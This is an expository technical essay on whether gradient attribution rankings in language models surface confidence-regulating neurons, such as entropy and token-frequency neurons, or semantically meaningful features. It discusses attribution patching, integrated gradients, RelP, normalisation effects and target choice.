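# Does gradient attribution to output probability find confidence regulators or semantic features?

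## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that reads a text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a model by its internal components. Even small models have hundreds of thousands of components, so researchers need a way to choose which to study. A common method is gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly a small change in each component (a neuron or an attention head, say) would alter a chosen output, and ranks the components by the result. People study the top-ranked components to learn how a model arrived at an answer. They also turn these components up or down to change what the model does, sometimes in the hope of making it safer.

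A high attribution rank shows that a component affects the output, but not that it has anything to do with the content of the answer.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scored the model's neurons with a gradient method and used the scores to select 257. Another model had automatically written descriptions of these neurons, and the researchers picked by hand 23 whose descriptions looked meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including the kinds one would hope the ranking would find: one responds to Texas, another pushes the model to name a capital, and a third, in the last two of the model's 32 layers, pushes it to say "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital,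 but of a different state.

Suppose the list also contained a neuron that ranked as high as a "say Austin" neuron but had no connection to Austin, Texas or capitals. Whenever it is active, it lowers the probability of the most likely tokens and raises the probability of unlikely ones. It would change the probability of "Austin" here and of "sodium" in a chemistry question in the same way. This neuron is hypothetical. Arora and colleagues report none like it, though their settings would probably have hidden one. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that such neurons exist in several families of models. A component at the top of a ranking for the probability of "Austin" could therefore be of either kind, and the question is which.

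### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the stream. If $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ are what attention and the MLP contribute there, then

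$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}.$$

The MLP has a wide hidden layer, and each entry of that layer is a neuron. Neuron $i$ has an activation $n_i$, which depends on the text, and an output vector $w_i$, which is fixed after training. It adds $n_i w_i$ to the stream, so the direction stays the same and the amount varies. This makes the neuron a convenient unit of analysis. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many components to account for the model's behaviour when they scored neuron activations as when they scored the entries of the MLP's summed output.

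After the last layer the model normalises the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector $x$ from each entry and divides by the standard deviation; RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, then turns the result into one score for each token, its logit. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test animal, this step goes from 768 numbers to 50,257. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

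$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Because of the division inside the normalisation, a component that lengthens the stream without pointing it towards any particular token shrinks every logit by the same factor. Entropy neurons, the main kind of confidence regulator that Stolfo and colleagues describe, work this way.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, is the usual measure of how concentrated the resulting distribution is, and so of token confidence. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) treats low entropy as high confidence and scores a whole chain of arithmetic by the highest entropy at any number the model computes in it. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, for which they have no precise definition.

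We can compare the two neurons in a toy version of the Dallas question with a vocabulary of three tokens. The logits of "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" start at 4, 2 and 1. We then either switch on a flattening neuron that doubles the length of the stream, or switch off a neuron that had been adding 1.16 to the logit of "Austin".

| | Logits (Austin, Texas, Dallas) | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
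| Start | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Flattening neuron on | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.91 |
| "Austin" neuron off | 2.84, 2, 1 | 0.63, 0.27, 0.10 | 0.88 |

Both changes lower the probability of "Austin" by the same amount and raise the entropy by nearly the same amount, so a change in entropy is not enough to show that a component only regulates confidence. They differ in how they affect the other tokens. "Texas" is still 2.7 times as likely as "Dallas" after the "Austin" neuron is turned off, but turning on the flattening neuron lowers that ratio from 2.7 to 1.6.

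### Calibration, ablation and steering

Confidence is one thing and justified confidence another. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out right about 80% of the time. To measure this, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, sort a model's predictions into bins by the probability of the chosen answer, take the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

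$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. On 60 of them it gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40 it gives its chosen option a probability of 0.6 and gets 20 right, an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. If a flattening component lowers the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the ECE drops to zero. If it overshoots, to 0.7 and 0.45, the ECE is 0.08. The model gives the same 100 answers in all three cases, 68 of them right. Calibration can therefore improve or worsen substantially without any change in accuracy, and a component that regulates confidence won't necessarily regulate it well on every input.

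To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation replaces its activation with zero or with its average over many texts. The average is often safer, since zero may be a value that later layers never receive in normal use. Steering changes the activation to change the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues steer by multiplying the activation by a factor. A factor of 0 turns a neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its activation. They did this to a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and in most cases could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

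The component can also be a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature or latent, will have one readable meaning. They can score, ablate and steer these features just as they would neurons.

### Three kinds of component

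The type of a high-ranking component depends on how it behaves under intervention and across texts. Three types matter here, and each has its own test.

*Calibration components* change the spread of the output distribution regardless of topic. The test for one is whether its effect preserves the ranking of tokens. Dividing all logits by the same positive number never reorders them, whereas lowering only the logit of "Austin" by more than 2 in the toy example puts "Texas" on top. A small enough change to one token's logit also preserves the ranking, so the component must be tested at several strengths. Stolfo and colleagues ran a version of this test on LLaMA 2 7B. On 4,000 tokens of text, they replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its mean and found a group of neurons for which this changed the entropy but hardly ever changed the top token.

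*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy far more than the loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next). In copies of the model retrained to run without LayerNorm, the same ablation left the loss almost unchanged, as expected if the neurons act through the normalisation. A neuron's effect identifies it as an entropy neuron more reliably than the length of its output vector does. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually long output vectors, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama 3 8B their output vectors are shorter than those of other neurons.

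The ranking test misses one group of calibration components, the token frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues also discovered. These neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which can reorder tokens. They still count as calibration components because the shift follows the same pattern across the whole vocabulary on any subject, and moves the output towards or away from plain token frequencies. Identifying them requires measuring how much of their effect remains after the shift along that pattern is removed.

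*Token-promoting components* make particular tokens more or less likely, and the test is whether the effect is specific to those tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score this by amplifying an SAE feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checking whether the tokens that the feature's output direction favours become more likely. One feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, scores 0.81 on a scale whose maximum is close to 1, and moderate steering with it makes the model write about hair. But a component can be specific to certain tokens without those tokens sharing much meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents in the same model that promote tokens by their first letter; for one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with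 R. Even in the "say Austin" group, one neuron's automatic description is "words ending in 'un'".

*Semantic features* track a property of the text's meaning. To test for one, we can hold the next token fixed and check whether the activity still follows the meaning. The agreement sentences that Arora and colleagues used allow this test. In "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars", the token after the subject noun is "near" both times, yet a layer-17 neuron that contributes at that noun responds to plural nouns across several languages. The same test would separate the neurons in the Dallas example. A "Texas" neuron should be active before "Austin" in a text on state capitals but inactive before "Austin" in a text on the film spy Austin Powers. A neuron that only promotes the word "Austin" should be active in both.

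Features of this kind are not rare. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) start by observing that trained transformers compute abstract features that look redundant for predicting the immediate next token, and they trace how training produces these features. Ranking features by their attribution to the next token's probability could easily miss them.

The kinds can overlap, but they do so less than one might expect. Arad and colleagues also measured how closely the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes at the output. Features that scored high on this measure rarely scored high for their effect on the output. One layer-8 feature that responds to "primary" scored 0.82 on the first measure and almost zero on the second. Amplifying it did little until, at high strength, the model began repeating "school". The first measure compares lists of tokens, so it is only a proxy for whether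 a feature tracks meaning, but the results suggest that the components most useful for reading a text tend not to be the ones that most affect the output.

### Late, output-related and calibrating

A latent can be in a late layer and related to the output without being a calibration component. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last, Sun and colleagues found a pair of SAE latents whose activity closely follows the entropy of the output. Ablating the pair lowers the entropy, but by much less if the normalisation factor is held constant. The first-letter latents in the same layer are output-related but are not calibration components. Calibration components also make up only a small share of the layer's latents. Only 0.4% of the latents line up appreciably with the directions that the unembedding almost ignores, and ablating some of those had a negligible effect on entropy.

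Output-related components also appear well before the final layer. Arad and colleagues find them mostly in the last third of the layers, and the "say a capital" neurons in Llama are between layers 17 and 23 of 32. Joshi and colleagues find that calibration keeps shifting over several upper layers after accuracy has settled, so it isn't confined to the final layer either. A top-ranked neuron's late position is therefore weak evidence of whether it regulates confidence or represents a semantic feature.

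### The argument under examination

The worry about gradient rankings can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises and a conclusion. Parts of this argument appear in the literature, but none of the works named here defends all of it.

1. A component ranks high by gradient when it has leverage over the output distribution.
2. Late calibration components have much of that leverage.
3. So calibration components dominate the rankings.
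4. Scaling a calibration component changes how far a model hedges and leaves what it knows as it was.

Therefore, claims to have steered a model overstate the change when they rest on such rankings.

Gradients pick out components with large effects almost by construction. A reader of *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post about ranking the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, argued that even if neurons were random, sorting them by gradient would turn up a few with a large effect. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) took gradients of a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's final layer. The features with the highest gradient scores generally had much larger effects under steering than features chosen because their activity correlated with the concept, but they were slightly less selective for the intended concept.

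The weakest step is inferring from their leverage that calibration components dominate the ranking. This follows only if the ranking measures the kind of leverage they have, which depends on how it is set up. The post's author replied that the scores multiply each gradient by the difference in activation between two nearly identical prompts, such as one about Dallas and one about San Francisco, so a powerful neuron that is equally active on both scores close to zero. This seems right, but a confidence neuron that happens to respond differently to the two prompts would not be filtered out.

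Current methods also tend to take gradients of quantities other than output probability. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the difference between two logits for its gradient baselines. Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits for the Dallas question. They treated the normalisation factor as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradients omit the effect that an entropy neuron has through that factor. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also holds the factor constant, and uses the ranking only to choose candidates for causal tests. An argument about rankings by probability does not automatically apply to any of these methods.

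The claim about hedging and knowledge is plausible for entropy neurons, because removing them seldom changes the top token. The claim does not cover the "say a capital" neuron, which ranked high and could change the answer from "Austin" to "Texas" on its own. It is less clear whether even that changes what the model knows, since a model that answers "Texas" to one question may still name the capital correctly when the question is worded differently.

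## What a gradient toward an output probability measures

The most reliable way to find out how much a component matters is to change it and run the model again. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Each copy needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), and there are many activations to copy. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

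A gradient replaces these billions of runs with one backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust a network's weights. The pass gives the derivative of one chosen number, the attribution target, with respect to every activation. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a neuron or swapping in its activation from another prompt is often a large change. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they use derivatives to estimate the effects of large changes.

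### Four attribution methods

Let $m$ be the attribution target, $n$ a neuron's activation on the prompt of interest, and $n'$ a baseline activation. The quantity to estimate is $m(n) - m(n')$, the change in the target when the neuron's activation changes from $n'$ to $n$.

Activation times gradient uses a baseline of zero:

$$A = n\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

This would be exact if the target were a linear function of the activation.

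Attribution patching takes the baseline from a second prompt:

$$A = (n - n')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced the method as a fast approximation to activation patching. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many components are scored. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for scoring every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then testing them with stricter experiments. Kramár and colleagues likewise run activation patching on the top-ranked components to weed out false positives.

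Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to repair a failure of single gradients. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives the input no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight path from the baseline:

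$$A = (n - n')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\,n' + \alpha (n - n')} d\alpha.$$

If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral equals $m(n) - m(n')$ exactly, and the only error comes from approximating it with a finite number of steps. This takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of models with 8 billion parameters or more. Versions that use less compute move all components at once, but their scores are no longer exact for any one component.

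The fourth method, relevance patching or RelP, keeps to a single backward pass but computes the gradient in a linearised copy of the model:

$$A = (n - n')\,\frac{\partial m_{\mathrm{lin}}}{\partial n}.$$

The copy gives the same output as the original on this prompt. In the backward pass, it treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and it splits credit equally between any two activations the model multiplies together. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify which of two people received something. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Arora and colleagues used RelP with a zero baseline for the Dallas question.

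### The direct term and the scale term

Any of these methods can use an output probability as its target. What the gradient then contains is easiest to see for a neuron in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding lie between the neuron and the logits. Let the stream $x$ have $d$ entries and length $|x|$. RMSNorm divides $x$ by $|x|/\sqrt{d}$. If we fold its learned weights into $W_U$ and ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the logits are

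$$z = s\,W_U x, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|x|}.$$

Raising the activation $n$ slightly pushes $x$ in the direction of the neuron's output vector $w$. This adds $s\,(W_U w)_t$ to the logit of each token $t$, per unit of $n$. It also changes the length of the stream, by a proportion $\kappa = x \cdot w / |x|^2$ per unit of $n$, and dividing by a greater length shrinks all logits by that proportion. Together,

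$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial n} = s\,(W_U w)_t - \kappa\, z_t.$$

The log probability of token $y$ is $z_y - \ln \sum_v e^{z_v}$. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is the probability-weighted mean of the logits' derivatives, so

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial n} = \underbrace{s\Big[(W_U w)_y - \sum_v p_v (W_U w)_v\Big]}_{\text{direct term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{x \cdot w}{|x|^2}\Big[z_y - \sum_v p_v z_v\Big]}_{\text{scale term}}.$$

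The direct term is large when $w$ raises the logit of $y$ relative to those of the other tokens that currently have some probability. The scale term depends on how far $w$ points along the stream, not on whether the unembedding responds to $w$. A likely token has a logit above the weighted mean, so a neuron that lengthens the stream makes that token less likely. A neuron that points against the stream shortens it and sharpens the distribution.

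Both terms are nonzero for most neurons. Entropy neurons affect the output mainly through the scale term, whereas token frequency neurons affect it through the direct term. The formula also holds for a neuron in an earlier layer if $w$ is the neuron's total effect on the final stream, including its effect through later layers. With LayerNorm, the mean must first be subtracted from both $x$ and $w$.

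A component's product $n\kappa$ is its share of the stream's squared length. A share can be negative, but the shares add up to exactly 1 because the stream is the sum of the component outputs. Under activation times gradient, a component's scale score is minus its share times the gap between $z_y$ and the weighted mean logit.

### Two routes to the same probability

Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, so that the first has a probability of about 0.867. If one component makes the stream 10% longer, the logits become 3.64, 1.82 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to about 0.841. If another component instead raises the second logit by 0.23, that probability falls to about the same value. Neither change alters the ranking of the tokens. As in the toy version of the Dallas question, the two changes differ only in the odds between the other two tokens.

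An attribution method that targets the top token's probability cannot measure those odds. The table gives gradient-based scores under several targets for these two components and for a third, which adds 0.5 to every logit and so changes no probability.

| Target | Lengthens stream by 10% | Raises second logit by 0.23 | Raises all logits by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of top token | −0.026 | −0.023 | 0 |
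| Log probability of top token | −0.030 | −0.027 | 0 |
| Logit of top token | −0.40 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Top logit minus second | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Top logit minus third | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability, frozen normalisation | 0 | −0.027 | 0 |

Simply changing the target can put any of the three components at the top of the list.

### Choosing the target

Gradient attribution has no standard target. Kramár and colleagues list the next-token loss, the difference in log probability between a right and a wrong token, and the probability of the right token as common choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on setup even for activation patching, the method that the gradients approximate.

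On one prompt, a gradient ranks components the same way whether the target is a probability or its logarithm, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_y$, which is the same for all components. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show an example from an image classifier in which heatmaps of the important regions looked almost identical for the two targets when the method took its gradient at one point. The heatmaps differed for a method that follows a path of inputs, since $p_y$ changes along the path.

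Once one averages over prompts, the choice does matter. The gradient of the log probability can be rewritten as a sum over the rivals of $y$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial n} = \sum_{v \neq y} p_v\, \frac{\partial (z_y - z_v)}{\partial n}.$$

The gradient of an answer's log probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of its logit differences with each rival, where each weight is the rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the heatmaps of image classifiers. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the answer's probability. For the gradient of the probability itself, each weight is multiplied by $p_y$, so the total is $p_y(1 - p_y)$. An average of log-probability gradients over prompts therefore gives a prompt whose answer has probability 0.05 nineteen times the weight of one whose answer has probability 0.95.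 An average of probability gradients weights those two prompts equally, and gives about five times as much weight to a prompt whose answer has probability 0.5.

As a prediction becomes certain, the rivals' probabilities in the same sum go to zero, and so does the scale term. With only two tokens and a logit margin of 5, the bracket in the scale term is 0.033, whereas it would be 5 if the target were the logit difference. When the target is log probability, the direct term shrinks by the same factor, $1 - p_y$, so calibration components do not lose rank within a single confident prompt. They may even gain rank, since the scale term is also proportional to the margins, which are larger on confident prompts. But they lose weight in an average over prompts with different levels of confidence.

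The choice between logits and probabilities came up earlier in work on image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to generate an image that a network would score highly for a given class, such as a breed of dog. They maximised the class's logit because an image can raise the class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the optimisation to focus on the class itself. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less clear. The component that raises the second logit in the table above is an example of the effect they were avoiding, because it changes the top token's probability without changing its logit.

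Seven years later, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out a serious problem with this choice. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After a small alteration to the network, heatmaps based on logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those based on probabilities did not change.

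The problem also arises in ordinary language models. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row leaves all probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of every logit. Arora and colleagues' target for the Dallas question, the sum of the five highest logits, has the same problem, because a neuron that raised all logits equally would score highly but have no effect on the answer.

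Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, and logits for methods whose gradients would otherwise vanish when the network is nearly certain. Work on language models commonly uses the logit difference as a compromise, which equals the difference in log probability. Shifts common to all tokens cancel in it, and it does not flatten out as the model becomes confident. However, it is still sensitive to changes of scale, through a term $-\kappa(z_y - z_k)$ for a rival token $k$, which is proportional to the margin between the two tokens. A component that only lengthens the stream can therefore have a very large score on prompts where the model strongly prefers the right answer.

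### Frozen normalisation

Frozen normalisation treats $|x|$ as a constant when computing gradients, which deletes the scale term. The usual reason for doing this is that attribution scores otherwise cancel, which is a separate concern from confidence. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves that when activation times gradient is passed backwards through LayerNorm, the scores of all inputs to the normalisation add up to almost zero, whatever the target. This happens because multiplying the whole stream by a constant has no effect after normalisation. In the three-token example, the direct scores of everything in the stream add up to +0.298 for the top token's log probability, and the scale scores add up to −0.298.

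Scores that always sum to zero cannot be read as shares of the output. Ali and colleagues therefore proposed holding the normalisation factor constant, and RelP adopts their rule. The frozen scores for a logit then sum to the logit itself (leaving aside any bias terms), so each looks like a component's contribution. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the component that lengthens the stream now scores zero, although it had the highest score for log probability.

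How much this matters depends on the component. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares each attention head's true direct effect on the logit of the correct token with an estimate that freezes the final normalisation. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimates for GPT-2 Small were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Since the comparison uses raw logits, some of that error may be a shift common to all tokens, which softmax would cancel. Single neurons usually write far less to the residual stream than a whole attention head does. For 100 randomly chosen final-layer neurons in the same model, Stolfo and colleagues found that holding the normalisation factor fixed did not significantly change the neurons' effect on the loss, though it did for entropy neurons.

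Frozen normalisation is a good approximation for most neurons but a very bad one for the group most relevant here. The high correlations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report don't contradict this, because they measure agreement across whole MLP and attention outputs, on pairs of prompts that differ only in who gives and who receives, where confidence should hardly change. Their method also changes several rules at once, so the improvement may not come from the normalisation rule. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate in models without any LayerNorm, which suggests that most of its errors come from elsewhere.

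### When the change is large

Even with the scale term included, a gradient can misjudge its size. Suppose a neuron writes in a direction in which the rest of the stream has no component, so that $x = r + n w$ with $r$ at right angles to $w$. Let $f = n^2|w|^2/|x|^2$ be the neuron's share of the squared length. By Pythagoras, removing the neuron leaves a stream of length

$$|r| = |x|\sqrt{1 - f} \approx |x|\left(1 - \tfrac{f}{2}\right).$$

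Activation times gradient predicts that the length falls by the fraction $n\kappa = f$, which is twice the actual fall to leading order. It overestimates the fall because, at least for moderate shares, the gradient is steeper at the neuron's current activation than at any point between there and zero.

In the three-token example, a neuron of this kind that makes the stream 10% longer accounts for 17% of the stream's squared length. Activation times gradient gives the neuron a score of −0.057 for the log probability of the top token, but its real effect is −0.030.

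Integrated gradients with a zero baseline avoid the error. The average gradient along the path gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\alpha\, n^2 |w|^2}{|r|^2 + \alpha^2 n^2 |w|^2}\, d\alpha = \ln \frac{|x|}{|r|},$$

which is exactly the change in the logarithm of the length.

The result of attribution patching depends on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient. Nanda uses the corrupted prompt, which has been altered to change the answer, while Kramár and colleagues use the original. If our neuron is active on one prompt and silent on the other, its scale score is about double the true effect when the gradient comes from the prompt where it is active, and zero when the gradient comes from the other. Both errors shrink if other components have already written much in direction $w$, because the length then changes almost in proportion to $n$.

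This is a special case of a wider problem. Zhang and Wang write the error of attribution patching as

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) - \nabla m \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $a$ is the component's activation, $\delta$ the change in it and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the target. They used the log probability of the correct token as the target and compared gradient estimates with activation patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 that was seventh by its true effect came 27th in the gradient ranking. Adding the second-order term, which costs one more backward pass, moved it up to twelfth.

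The same correction would remove the twofold error to leading order for the neuron at right angles to the stream. Zhang and Wang consider LayerNorm nearly linear in normal use, and trace most of the error to other nonlinear steps after the patched component. That seems right for typical components, but a neuron that makes up a sizeable share of the stream's length is not typical.

Gradient attribution can also underestimate a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues describe components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. A small proportional error in either effect can then make the estimate far smaller than the true total. The direct and scale terms can cancel in the same way, as in a neuron that promotes the right answer but also increases the norm of the residual stream.

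### Matched prompts

The baseline influences a ranking as much as the target does. If a neuron's activation is 5.0 on one prompt and 4.8 on a matched prompt, using the matched prompt as the baseline gives the neuron only 4% of the score it would get with a baseline of zero.

Nanda's example uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". In the corrupted version Mary gives the bag, and the answer is "John". The model recognises that a name should come next in much the same way in both versions, so this computation cancels out of the differences between them. The target is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", so the effects of components that favour both names equally also cancel. *How to think about activation patching* describes taking this difference as a way to control for the circuits that decide whether to output a name at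 all.

Nanda also describes a fixed bias related to word frequency. "John" is a more common name than "Mary", and a constant in the final LayerNorm raises its logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, a third of the model's total logit difference of 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles cancels this bias. It should also cancel the effect of a token frequency neuron that is equally active on all of these prompts.

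This filter doesn't remove calibration components when the two prompts differ in how predictable the next token is. Swapping two names should barely change that. But in the factual-recall tests, Zhang and Wang made the second prompt by replacing one token with a random one, which could easily make the model much less confident in its answer. The averaging method also matters. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. As a result, a confidence neuron that fluctuates at random between the prompts of a pair gets a nonzero score, whereas a signed average would tend towards zero.

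### What follows for the first premise

The argument's first premise was that a component ranks high by gradient when changing it would change the output distribution. If the target is a probability or log probability and the normalisation is not held fixed, this is roughly true in one direction. A high score means that a small change in the component would change the chosen token's probability. A larger change usually would too, though perhaps by half or twice the amount implied by the score. If the target is a raw logit, a high score may not mean even this, because a component that raises all logits equally scores high but has no effect on the output probabilities.

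A component can strongly affect the output distribution and still score zero. This can happen when it only moves probability between tokens other than the target, when it is equally active on two matched prompts, or when it works only through a normalisation factor that the method has frozen. Calibration components can still rank high, but their influence on the distribution does not guarantee it.

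The premise also does not establish that calibration components have more leverage than others. The two terms give a way to compare them. In the three-token example, the top token's logit exceeds its rivals' logits by 2.24 on average, weighting each rival by its probability. To match the log-probability score of a component that adds 1 to the top token's logit, a component that only lengthens the stream would have to make up 45% of the stream's squared length ($1/2.24$). If the average margin were 10, a share of 10% would be enough. Whether calibration components dominate a ranking by probability therefore depends on how much of the final stream they make up and how confident the model already is.

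## Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons do little except increase the norm of the residual stream. Researchers found them in the 2019 GPT-2 models and worked out between 2023 and 2024 how they act. Work from 2025 and 2026 found related structures in newer models, but some of it suggests the original account is too simple.

### Discovery in GPT-2

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found the first examples while building a tool that draws a model's forward pass as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually long output vectors that did not favour any particular topic. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons add a roughly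 constant bias to the residual stream, and called them regularization neurons. They did not test this by intervening on the neurons.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, began by looking at the neurons with the largest weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Most of these neurons in their copy of GPT-2 Medium responded to the beginning of a text. The neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights was in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the logits. Yet its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron in the model, so it had almost no direct influence on the prediction.

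To find out what the neuron did, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised the neuron's activation, the normalisation factor increased greatly and the output distribution flattened, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron.

They also found a neuron in the previous layer whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction to the entropy neuron's (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the entropy. For the two neurons to have opposite effects, the residual stream must already have a component along the entropy neuron's output vector, which the entropy neuron adds to and the other neuron subtracts from. Otherwise both would increase the stream's norm. The constantly active neurons that Katz and Belinkov found might supply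 this component, but neither paper tests that.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that forcing an activation to a chosen value does not establish that the model uses the neuron in this way on ordinary text. In some cases in their experiment, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

Entropy neurons are also a small minority in the late layers. The last few layers of the same models contain many suppression neurons, which each lower the logits of one group of tokens, such as those with an opening bracket. These neurons are most active when the next token does belong to the group, which led Gurnee and colleagues to suggest that they lower the probability of a plausible but uncertain guess. If so, they also regulate confidence, but only about their own group of tokens, whereas entropy neurons do so on any topic.

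### The near-null space of the unembedding

Stolfo and colleagues explained how a neuron with large weights can have so little direct effect on the logits. They first searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{|u_t|\,|w|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and each token's row. When it is low, the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, which hardly changes the probabilities. They selected six neurons for closer study.

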